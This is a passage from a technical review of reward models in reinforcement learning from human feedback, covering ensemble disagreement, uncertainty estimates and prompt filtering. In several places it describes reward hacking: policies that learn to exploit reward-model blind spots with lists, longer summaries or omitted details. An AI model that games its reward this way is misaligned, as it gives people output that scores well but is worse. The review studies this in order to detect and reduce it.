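Inconsistency between languages also depends on the model. In their work on cultural awareness, Zhang and colleagues found low consistency between languages in every reward model they tested, although the better models were more consistent. They suspect the cause is the mix of languages used to train the language model underneath. A reward model built on Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese, was most consistent when the prompts were in Chinese.

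### Long documents and computer tasks

Reward models are also much less accurate in tests on long inputs and on agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. These tests mostly use generative reward models, whose verdicts can't show whether scores rise or fall.

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji et al., 2025) tested four such models on choosing between two answers to a question about a text. Most did well when the text was under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, all four were right less than half the time, and their accuracy didn't recover on longer texts. One large Llama model got every comparison wrong on a reasoning task with 128,000 tokens.

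Accuracy may have fallen below 50 percent because the models often failed to give their verdict in the required format, and unreadable verdicts counted as wrong. With 150 comparisons at each length, an accuracy of 45 percent is also within the range expected from guessing. The results therefore mostly show that the verdicts had become useless, not that the models had come to prefer the worse answer.

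*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) collected 272 attempts by agents to complete tasks on a computer, such as editing a spreadsheet. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Seven models then judged the attempts from screenshots.

General models judged attempts at computer tasks better than models trained on those tasks, including one trained specifically to judge such attempts. This suggests that unfamiliarity wasn't the main problem. In a sample of 53 errors, 36 percent came from faulty reasoning and 30 percent from misreading the screen. A reward model can therefore fail on a new kind of task because it lacks a necessary skill, which training data from that domain may not supply.

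### Detectors that don't rely on a low score

A more direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to look at the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from the text before producing a score. If the representation is far from those of familiar texts, the input is probably unfamiliar, whatever its score.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, argue that this kind of uncertainty isn't well defined for the usual reward model, because pairwise training leaves the prompt offset open. They instead train a model that reads both responses together and predicts the difference in their rewards, where the offset cancels. The model then divides its raw prediction g by an uncertainty u:

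predicted difference = g / u, where u = √(1 + λd)

Here d is small if the training data contained many similar pairs and large if it contained few, and λ sets how much d affects the prediction. With λ = 1 and a raw prediction of 2, a familiar pair with d = 0.2 gets a difference of 1.83, which implies an 86 percent preference for the better response. An unfamiliar pair with d = 3 gets a difference of 1, which implies 73 percent. Unfamiliarity therefore moves the prediction towards an even split rather than a low score.

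Xu and colleagues trained this model on HelpSteer2 preferences. Its uncertainty was higher on two benchmarks outside its training data, and its accuracy on them fell as uncertainty rose. So the measure helps identify unreliable comparisons. But it applies to pairs of responses, so it can't show whether a prompt's scores are too high or too low overall.

#### Unfamiliar responses with high scores

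Reward hacking provides the clearest examples of unfamiliar responses that score high. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to compress each response into a short list of numbers that keeps mainly what matters for predicting preferences. They then measured how far each response was from the responses the policy wrote before reinforcement learning:

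distance = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

The vector s represents the response, μ is the average of the earlier responses, and Σ describes how they vary. With two unrelated features, a response that is 3 standard deviations from the average on one and 4 on the other has a distance of 5.

Responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were consistently much farther away than normal ones, across four language models and fifteen datasets. The policy learned to write these responses because they score well, so a filter for low scores would miss them. But Miao and colleagues didn't find the same pattern in ordinary reward models, so a developer can't simply apply this distance to an existing one.

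#### A penalty for prediction error

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose a detector that does work with an existing reward model. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The predictor should be accurate on responses like those it was trained on and inaccurate on others, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. They subtract the error from the score:

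cautious score = r(x, y) − λ × ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖²

If λ is 0.5, a response with a score of 2.0 and an error of 3.0 gets a cautious score of 0.5. A response with a score of 1.2 and an error of 0.4 gets 1.0, so it is selected instead.

The researchers had a small Llama model write up to 512 responses to each question and used a reward model from OpenAssistant to pick one. They trained the predictor only on responses to school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct when there were 512 responses to choose from.

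| Questions | Reward model alone | Smallest error alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

With smaller samples, the reward model alone had reached 79.3, 11.5 and 17.3 percent. As the sample grew, the highest-scoring response was more often wrong. On mixed reasoning, the kind of question least like GSM8K, it was almost never correct.

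Part of the benefit probably comes from formatting. The instructions required the final answer in a particular form, many of the high-scoring wrong responses did not use that form, and the predictor had learned what typical responses look like. Choosing the most typical response would then help even if the predictor's error were unrelated to the reward model's reliability.

Yu, Wu and Block also looked at individual responses with low reward model scores but small prediction errors. Many were well formed and followed the instructions. One correctly worked out how many rodents a pet shop had and gave the answer in the required form. The reward model ranked it 976th of 1,000, and the cautious score ranked it first. In another case, the reward model gave a correct loan interest calculation a low score and a wrong one a high score.

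One explanation is that such responses score low because they fall outside the style that the reward model learned to prefer. If so, the score measures how closely a response resembles the preferred responses in the training data more than how good it is. But the predictor was trained on the policy's responses, not on the reward model's training data, so a small error only shows that a response is typical of the policy. It could equally be that the reward model often saw short answers like these in training and still scores them wrongly. To decide between these explanations, a developer would have to compare the responses with the reward model's training data.

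## What disagreement among reward models reveals

A reward model can output a score of −2 whether its training data contained thousands of similar responses or none. To judge how far to trust a score, developers often train several reward models, called an ensemble, and compare their outputs. If every member scores a response near −2, the score at least doesn't depend on the randomness of one training run.

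The spread of scores across reward models might also help explain why a prompt scores low. A hard task and an unfamiliar input can have the same mean reward, but the scores would probably vary more for the unfamiliar input.

### Mean and spread

If K reward models give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, the ensemble's score is usually their mean, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

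spread = √{[(r₁ − mean)² + … + (r_K − mean)²] / (K − 1)}

Suppose three reward models score a cover letter −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8, and a translation −4, −1 and 2. Both responses have a mean of −1, but the spread is 0.2 for the letter and 3 for the translation. Some developers subtract the spread from the mean to be cautious, which gives −1.2 for the letter and −4 for the translation.

#### False disagreement

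Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons can give different scores and still rank the responses in the same order, which is all that people judged. In this invented example, three such models score two responses to the same prompt.

| | Response A | Response B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward model 3 | −3.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 |
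| Spread | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

All three reward models imply that 73 percent of people would prefer response A, so the spread of 3 in their scores comes entirely from their prompt offsets. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that expected disagreement is always the sum of two terms, one for differences in offset and one for errors that vary with the response. Subtracting each reward model's overall average doesn't remove the first term, because a model's offset can vary between prompts. For example, a model may score poems 3 points too high and spreadsheets 3 points too low and still have an ordinary average.

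Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that differing offsets make an ensemble's median or lowest score meaningless. They add a penalty to the training loss for each pair:

η × [r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected)]²

where η is a small positive number. Reward model 1's scores add up to 5, so its penalty is 25η. Lowering both scores by 2.5 brings the penalty to zero and leaves the gap, and therefore the preference loss, as it was. The same reasoning moves all three models to scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and the false disagreement disappears.

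The penalty makes the spread among reward models easier to interpret, but it makes the mean reward less useful for filtering prompts. It pulls the average reward of every training pair towards zero, whether both responses were excellent or both were terrible. Reward models that learn from ratings don't need the penalty, because the ratings already constrain the level of the rewards, so they seem the better choice for interpreting the mean and the spread together.

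### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues also ran an early experiment on where disagreement comes from. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models. They repeated this at three model sizes for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful chatbot, and writing news summaries that are faithful to the source.

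The table shows average accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data, with the standard deviation across the 25 models.

| Size (parameters) | Reddit summaries (%) | Chatbot replies (%) | Faithful summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

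On familiar data the 25 models were almost equally accurate, and a developer would have had little reason to prefer one to another. They diverged once the researchers used them to select or train for high scores. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, the others scored its pick lower than it did, and those from a different pretraining scored it much lower. Two reward models from different pretrainings chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time on the Reddit and chatbot tasks. (Random choices would differ 94 percent of the time.)

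As reinforcement learning trained the policy on Reddit summaries, the rank correlation between the reward models' scores fell, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. The correlation was also lower between reward models with different pretraining than between those that shared it. Most of the useful diversity therefore came from pretraining, which is more expensive than fine-tuning. Five reward models fine-tuned from the same language model share many of their mistakes.

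The researchers then averaged the scores of five reward models at a time to pick Reddit summaries. With the largest models, the summaries picked by ensembles whose members had different pretraining beat the original policy's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3 percent for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons. A separate language model also rated the ensembles higher, but its judgments revealed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's had.

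#### Where the members all went wrong

Some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained chatbot policies, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half for the ensemble and for three of its members, compared with only about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Policies trained for faithfulness wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details has fewer to get wrong.

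Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble estimates uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimates it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their examples are scores that were too high, but the argument also applies to scores that are too low. If short answers usually lost comparisons in the training data, every member may underrate a correct one-word answer.

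### Errors in common

The effect of a common error is easy to calculate. Suppose each reward model's error on a response is the sum of a part common to all members and an independent part of its own. With the offsets removed, Afrin and Shihab's result is

variance of the ensemble mean's error = Var(common) + Var(own) / K

expected value of spread² = Var(own)

An ensemble whose reward models disagree less can be less accurate. Suppose two ensembles have five models each. In the first, the models share a common error with a variance of 4, and each model's own error has a variance of 1. The error of their mean score then has a variance of 4.2, and the expected squared spread is 1. In the second, there is no common error, and each model's own error has a variance of 5. The mean's error then has a variance of 1, and the expected squared spread is 5.

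Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone aren't enough to detect an error that all the models share and that varies with the response. If five reward models all score an answer −2, the answer may deserve −2, or it may deserve 1 while every model underrates it by 3 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so any statistic calculated from them is too. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an answer key or a human judgement.

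*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts the contradictions that several models share, which gives a minimum for their shared error even when nobody knows the right answers. This evidence is limited because a consistent error produces no contradictions. For example, if a group of reward models always favours the longer answer, the count will miss that error.

#### How many independent opinions

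The overlap is usually expressed as an effective number of members, K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ], where K is the size of the panel and ρ is the average correlation between its members' errors. Afrin and Shihab estimate an effective number of about 1.5 for a panel of four, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* cites a similar result by Kohli (2026), in which nine leading language models acting as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

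The figure of 1.5 may be too pessimistic, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and they show that noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. Averaging did help in a test on school mathematics, which had an answer key. When choosing among 32 answers, averaging five reward models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a single model, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No more elaborate way of combining the scores did clearly better than the plain mean.

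*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical limit on what adding reward models to an ensemble can achieve. It considers a policy trained on the average score of n reward models drawn independently from the same training procedure. As n grows, the policy's true quality approaches what it would be with the procedure's average reward model, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Going from five members to twenty therefore halves the difference. If the procedure's average reward model is biased, adding members doesn't remove the bias. The theorem concerns an optimally trained policy, and the paper doesn't test it on real ensembles.

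### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich, tests four cheaper methods.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Language model underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Output heads | 20 small networks, each turning the model's internal representation into a score | Frozen |
| Low-rank adapters | 8 sets of small adjustments to the model's weights | Adjusted separately by each adapter |
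| Dropout | 20 random masks that switch off parts of the representation | Fine-tuned with DPO |
| Bayesian linear head | A bell curve of plausible weights for a single output layer | Frozen |

The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench. They started either from general Qwen language models or from Skywork reward models built on Qwen. Each method gives a response a score and an uncertainty, which together define an interval:

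score ± β × uncertainty

where β sets the width. The reward model counts as confident about a pair if the two intervals don't overlap. If response A has an interval from 1.5 to 2.5 and response B one from 0.3 to 1.3, the model is confident that A is better. (In the earlier example of three reward models, the offsets alone would make the intervals overlap, although every member preferred A. The ensembles of heads and adapters in *RewardUQ* use the penalty from Eisenstein and colleagues for this reason.)

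To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* rewards confidence in correct choices and penalises confidence in wrong ones. If a is the model's accuracy, and t and f are the shares of all pairs on which it is confidently right and confidently wrong, the ranking score is

t / [a + 0.2(1 − a)] − f / [(1 − a) + 0.2a]

If a model is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and is confident about 40 of those 80 and 4 of the other 20, it gets 0.476 − 0.111 = 0.365.

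By this measure, the Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of output heads did better when the training data was UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that freeze the language model did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general Qwen model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the representation.

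The methods differed less in calibration. The expected calibration error of their predicted preferences mostly stayed below 0.10. *RewardUQ* also measures how far the observed preference rate falls outside the predicted interval. This error was usually below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of output heads on the largest Qwen model. A model can do well on the interval measure by predicting wide intervals, since an interval from 0 to 100 percent can never be wrong.

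All these results concern pairs of responses to the same prompt, so they don't establish that a high uncertainty identifies unfamiliar prompts.

### Heads that share a frozen representation

Disagreement within an ensemble of output heads may reveal little, because each head scores a response using only the list of numbers that the language model computes for it. If that list is nearly the same for a right answer and a wrong one, every head will give the two answers nearly the same score. Training fifty heads instead of five won't make them disagree about a fact that the list leaves out.

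An early result fits this explanation. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and that using that uncertainty to choose examples for people to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because their reward models all started from the same pretrained language model.

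Robotics allows a clearer test because researchers can measure the error directly. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks, all using the same frozen image model, to predict how a simulated block would move when pushed. Under normal conditions, the networks' disagreement ranked the size of their errors fairly well (correlation 0.56). When the floor became slippery, the error rose to 2.8 times its usual size, but disagreement fell by about a quarter. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

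The three networks failed because they had all learned to ignore how the block responded to a push, even though the images contained evidence of the slippery floor. Surprisingly, the frozen representation was not the cause. Reward models could fail in the same way. If checking a calculation rarely helped to predict preferences in the training data, every head may ignore the calculation, even if the representation contains the information needed to check it.

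#### Why such heads can still disagree

Reward heads on the same language model sometimes give very different scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten heads on the same data and found that their scores for RewardBench responses had variances between 3 and 14, or standard deviations of roughly 1.7 to 3.7 points. This looks like evidence against the argument above.

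But much of this disagreement could be an artifact of the heads' random starting weights. The ten heads have 20,480 trainable weights in total, or 2,048 each, which suggests that each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Pairwise training changes these weights only in response to differences between the chosen and rejected responses. If some of the numbers encode the prompt's topic and are the same for both responses, their weights stay close to their random starting values, and each head gives each topic its own random offset. Whether this happened in the ten heads depends on whether anything in their training constrained the offsets. The spread across heads of the score gap between two responses to the same prompt would be a better measure of disagreement, because the offsets cancel.

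With a Bayesian linear head, the uncertainty about a response's score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the response's representation and H grows with the differences between chosen and rejected responses in training. Features that never differ within a pair add nothing to H, so they keep their full initial uncertainty. This is correct for the absolute score, which the pairs don't determine, but it can make a response look uncertain even when its rank among responses to the same prompt is clear.

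### Two kinds of uncertainty

So far, uncertainty has meant the reward model's lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, and not the aleatoric uncertainty in people's judgements. An ensemble that predicts probabilities can in principle separate the two. If p_k is the probability, according to member k, that a person prefers response A, then

total variance = variance of p_k across members + average of p_k × (1 − p_k)

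The variance of the reward models' probabilities is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p), where p is each model's probability. If three reward models all give a probability of 0.5, each rates the two options as equally likely to be preferred, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If they give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average probability is still 0.5 and the total uncertainty is still 0.25, but about 0.11 of that total is now epistemic and 0.14 is aleatoric.

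These estimates measure less than their names imply. An aleatoric part of 0.25 may mean that people hold strong and opposite views, or that the two responses are equally good and nobody cares which one wins. The epistemic part includes only ignorance that makes the ensemble members disagree. For ordinary language models, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides the loss due to missing knowledge into a part that an ensemble can detect and a part that it can't.

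#### Predicting the variance directly

Some reward models predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, as the section on disagreement between people described. *RewardUQ* leaves them out of its tests because they estimate aleatoric uncertainty. When they learn only from choices between two responses, the predicted probability that A wins is

Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every μ and σ by the same positive number leaves this probability unchanged. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of 76 percent, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10.

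The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the multiplier could even differ between prompts without worsening the fit. A high predicted variance may then be as arbitrary as a low mean. Zhang and colleagues' version mostly avoids this because it also learns from ties and slight preferences, with fixed cutoffs that set the scale. In Fang and colleagues' experiment on HelpSteer2, the predicted mean and standard deviation were strongly correlated, as if the model's predictions did not separate quality from disagreement.

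Their remedy is to label individual responses as above or below two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response's score has an 84 percent chance of exceeding −1 and a 50 percent chance of exceeding 1. The mean must then be 1 and the standard deviation 2. If the chance of exceeding −1 is 98 percent instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 1.

With these labels, the correlation between the predicted mean and standard deviation weakened. For a small Llama model trained on MultiPref with labels from a DeepSeek model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.2 to 80.4 percent. On the Chatbot Arena votes that Frick and colleagues collected, accuracy barely changed (57.7 against 58.2), and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model did slightly better than either, at 59.3 percent. Some of the gain on RewardBench may come simply from training on a strong model's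 judgments. Because the labels came from AI models instead of people, any offsets in the labelling model's scores can pass into the new reward model.

### Testing the predictions

If these estimates measured what their names suggest, one would expect the following patterns.

| Explanation | Mean score | Spread between reward models | Predicted variation in people's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary offset | Any | Large, unless training controls the offsets | Unaffected |
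| Hard task | Low | Small | Small |
| Defective prompt | Low | Small | Small |
| Blind spot common to all members | Low | Small | Small |
| Unfamiliar input | Any | Large | Any |
| Contested prompt | Middling | Small | Large |

#### Low mean, small spread

Reward models may all give low scores because the task is hard, the prompt is defective, or the models share a blind spot. In the first two cases the answers really are bad, but in the third they may be excellent. Agreement such as that between Skywork and ArmoRM therefore can't show that low-scoring prompts are hard, even if ten more reward models with similar training also agree.

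Reward models may also disagree on hard tasks. Their accuracy is often close to chance on questions that need specialist knowledge, and their scores can differ. Reward models also disagree on ordinary requests. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A developer who took every large spread as a sign of unfamiliar input would flag many everyday requests for advice or stories.

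#### Large spread

The best evidence that unfamiliar input causes disagreement comes from the experiment with 25 reward models, in which agreement fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. But the models agreed on long summaries and on answers full of lists, even though both were also far from the preference data. A large spread in scores may therefore be a reason to suspect unfamiliar input, but input can be unfamiliar without causing one.

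A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained three versions of a policy that differed in how strongly training kept them close to their starting model. An ensemble of three reward models then scored their answers. Average disagreement rose from 1.80 for the least restricted version to 2.03 and 2.09 for the others, while the answers moved closer to the centre of the reward models' training data. This evidence is weak because three values fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, and elsewhere the paper describes the same answers as lying in sparse regions of the training data.

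Reward models can also disagree about a familiar input because one model is right and the others are wrong. *Judging the Judges* warns that excluding the answers AI judges disagree on most could remove cases where only one judge correctly noticed a safety problem.

#### High predicted variance

Predicting how much judgements will vary helps identify some contested responses, but even Zhang and colleagues' best detectors were weak. Work on other subjective tasks suggests that such predictions also track disagreement less closely on new data. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) predicted which emotions people would see in short texts. Across 23 emotions, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation with annotators' disagreement of 0.49 on the validation data and 0.34 on the test data.

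Epistemic estimates also rise when people disagree, which makes a large spread harder to interpret. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a model judged emotions from photographs of faces. Its aleatoric estimates had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human disagreement, and its epistemic estimates had one of 0.59. Neither estimate alone was enough to tell an ambiguous face from an unfamiliar kind of image. Using both worked better, since ambiguous faces mostly had high aleatoric estimates and unfamiliar images had high epistemic ones.

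No one appears to have run this test on low-scoring prompts. It would need several human judgements of each response, a separate record of which prompts were unlike the reward models' training data, and reward models whose offsets didn't inflate the spread of their scores.

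## What to do with a low-scoring prompt

Published results support both dropping low-scoring prompts and training on them. The better choice depends on why a prompt scores low, and a few extra tests can often narrow down the cause.

### Why the filtering studies disagree

Xiao et al. and Yu et al. trained better policies after dropping low-scoring prompts, while Shen et al. trained a better one by keeping low-scoring prompts and dropping high-scoring ones. The three methods also differ in almost every other respect.

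| | Xiao: mean reward | Yu: R.I.P. | Shen: Pre-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Mean of 10 responses | Score and length of the worst of up to 64 responses, and reward gap | Score of the policy's answer against a reference answer |
| Score scale | Raw Skywork scores | Raw ArmoRM scores (human ratings for HelpSteer2) | 0 to 1, where 0.5 is a tie, normalised within each domain |
| Prompt pool | About 61,000 from UltraFeedback | 20,000 or 40,000 from WildChat, 10,161 from HelpSteer2 | 5 million new prompts, mostly from open sources, on top of an original million |
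| Prompts kept | Highest-scoring 30 percent | 23 to 50 percent | Lowest-scoring 10 percent of the new prompts |
| Training | DPO | DPO | PPO |
| Evaluation | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | The same two and WildBench | In-house tests, human raters |

The score scale probably matters most, because it changes which prompts count as low-scoring. About 90 percent of the new prompts in Pre-PPO scored above 0.5, so the lowest tenth is roughly the prompts on which the policy failed to beat its reference. A low prompt offset would not put a prompt in that group, since the reference answers the same prompt. The other two filters use raw scores, so they would tend to remove prompts with low offsets.

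PPO also gives the policy more opportunity than DPO to exploit the reward model. In the DPO experiments, the policy wrote its responses once, before training. In PPO, it keeps writing new ones for thousands of steps and can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. Shen and colleagues saw test scores rise throughout training on tasks that a program graded. Scores rose until about step 2,800 on tasks graded against a correct reference answer. They rose only until about step 2,100, and then fell, on tasks where a pairwise reward model had picked the reference. High-scoring prompts may therefore do harm in a long PPO run even if they are harmless in a short DPO run.

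DPO also handles uniformly bad answers differently from PPO. At the start of training, the policy is identical to its frozen copy, so every pair gets the same weight in the update (β/2 in the earlier formula), whether the two scores differ by 5 points or by 0.01. If all five answers to a prompt are useless, DPO still trains the policy to prefer the one that happened to score highest. PPO would change the policy very little, because each score would be close to the expected value. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues (2025), cited by Shen and colleagues, that very difficult examples make DPO less effective.

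Low scores may have different causes in the two prompt pools. WildChat consists of raw chat logs, including nonsense and fragments, so a low score there often means the prompt is defective. Pre-PPO's new prompts included many math and coding tasks, where a low score against a reference more often means a better answer exists.

The choice of evaluation seems less likely to explain the conflict, but it could hide part of the disagreement. Pre-PPO by itself helped the larger model on unfamiliar tasks and in science and mathematics, but not in following instructions. The other two studies use benchmarks of general requests, with a language model as the judge, so a policy could lose some skill in mathematics without losing many of those comparisons.

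None of the three papers varies these factors one at a time. A cleaner experiment would compute all three statistics on the same prompts, then train separately on the highest and lowest tenth by each statistic, with both DPO and PPO. This would take twelve training runs, plus two on random prompts for comparison.

It would also help if researchers stopped using "difficulty" for several measurements. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), for example, it is a property of a pair of responses and depends on how much more DPO training has raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one.

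### What a policy learns from a group of bad answers

In group-based reinforcement learning, a prompt is useful only if the policy's answers to it receive different rewards. GRPO gives each response an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that response more or less probable. *LatentRevise* (2026) writes it as

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation + ε)

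where rᵢ is the reward of response i and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a program gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the rewards have no effect on the policy. If one of the eight is right, it gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong answer gets about −0.38.

With a pass rate p and groups of G answers, the chance that all rewards in a group are equal is

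p^G + (1 − p)^G

In a group of eight responses, the chance that all pass or all fail is 0.8 percent at a pass rate of 50 percent, 66 percent at 5 percent, and 92 percent at 1 percent. The chance is also 66 percent at a pass rate of 95 percent, so a prompt the model nearly always solves is as uninformative as one it nearly always fails.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run on a task that the model could not do. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. Training for longer would not have helped, because there were no successes to reinforce.

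Such groups can still affect the policy through the penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. During training on these problems, the penalty dominated the updates. All-fail prompts can therefore keep a policy near its starting point without teaching it anything.

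#### Noise from a reward model

Reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so all-equal groups are rare when their scores are the reward. This can make matters worse, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If three equally useless answers score −3.01, −3.00 and −2.99, their advantages are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, the same as for three answers that score −5, −3 and −1. GRPO would then train just as strongly on differences that are probably noise.

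One remedy is to filter prompts by the spread of their scores as well as the mean. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) does this for a system that converts Japanese documents into structured data. It drops prompts with a very high mean as already solved, and prompts with a very low mean because the model may be unable to learn them or the reference answer may be wrong. It also requires a minimum standard deviation, and recommends choosing it from the observed distribution instead of reusing an old value. Because an invalid file format can lower the reward by itself, the paper separately checks how much of the spread remains among valid responses.

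#### When all-fail prompts do harm

Older algorithms don't subtract the group's mean reward, so prompts whose answers are all wrong directly affect training. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of Reinforce that gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer −1. If all four answers to a prompt are wrong, training makes all four less probable, but the rewards don't determine which other answers become more probable.

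Xiong and colleagues trained a small Llama model on mathematics problems and changed one part of the algorithm at a time. Removing prompts with only wrong answers gave the largest gain in reward. Removing prompts with only correct answers helped little, as did dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. A version of Reinforce that removed both kinds of prompt averaged 28.5 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 28.4 percent for GRPO and 24.2 percent for ordinary Reinforce. They conclude that GRPO does better than ordinary Reinforce mostly because it ignores prompts with only wrong answers.

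Another of their results complicates this conclusion. Subtracting the mean reward also gives every answer to an all-wrong prompt an advantage of zero, yet the version that only subtracted the mean did no better than ordinary Reinforce. Subtraction also changes the weights on answers to the remaining prompts. If one answer in four is correct, its weight goes from 1 to 1.5, and the weight of each wrong answer goes from −1 to −0.5. This change may have cancelled the benefit of giving all-wrong prompts no weight. All-wrong prompts seem to harm plain Reinforce, but the experiment doesn't show why GRPO works better.

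### Why spread can matter more than the mean

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a more general result about reward variance, the average squared distance of a prompt's scores from their mean. For language models that learn by policy gradient (the family that includes PPO and GRPO), the reward's push on the policy shrinks as this variance shrinks. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

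(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls to an eighth of its value, this minimum time doubles. Neither the reward model's accuracy nor the mean reward appears in the bound. The policy can therefore learn much more from a prompt whose answers score around −4 with a standard deviation of 2 than from one whose answers score around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but a filter on mean reward would keep only the second.

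Razin and colleagues tested this with a small Pythia language model and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of a response. One of their reward models ranked all responses as ArmoRM did but gave them very similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. Another had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66 percent of the policy's response pairs correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised true quality significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Across the reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

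These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but uninformative. They also compare reward models, using variance averaged over prompts, so they don't directly rank the prompts in a dataset. The proof does apply to single prompts, because it uses the fact that each prompt's gradient shrinks as its variance shrinks. GRPO weakens this link because it divides by the standard deviation.

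Variance also helps only if the reward model is right about which answers are better. Otherwise, a prompt with widely spread scores can push the policy strongly in the wrong direction. The policies that learned fastest early on sometimes got worse later through reward hacking.

This helps explain why R.I.P. succeeded with the opposite preference, discarding prompts with large reward gaps. In DPO, a large gap doesn't initially give a pair more weight, so discarding those prompts didn't sacrifice that advantage. And with 64 samples, a large gap may only mean that one response was a refusal or otherwise odd.

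### Results from training on hard prompts

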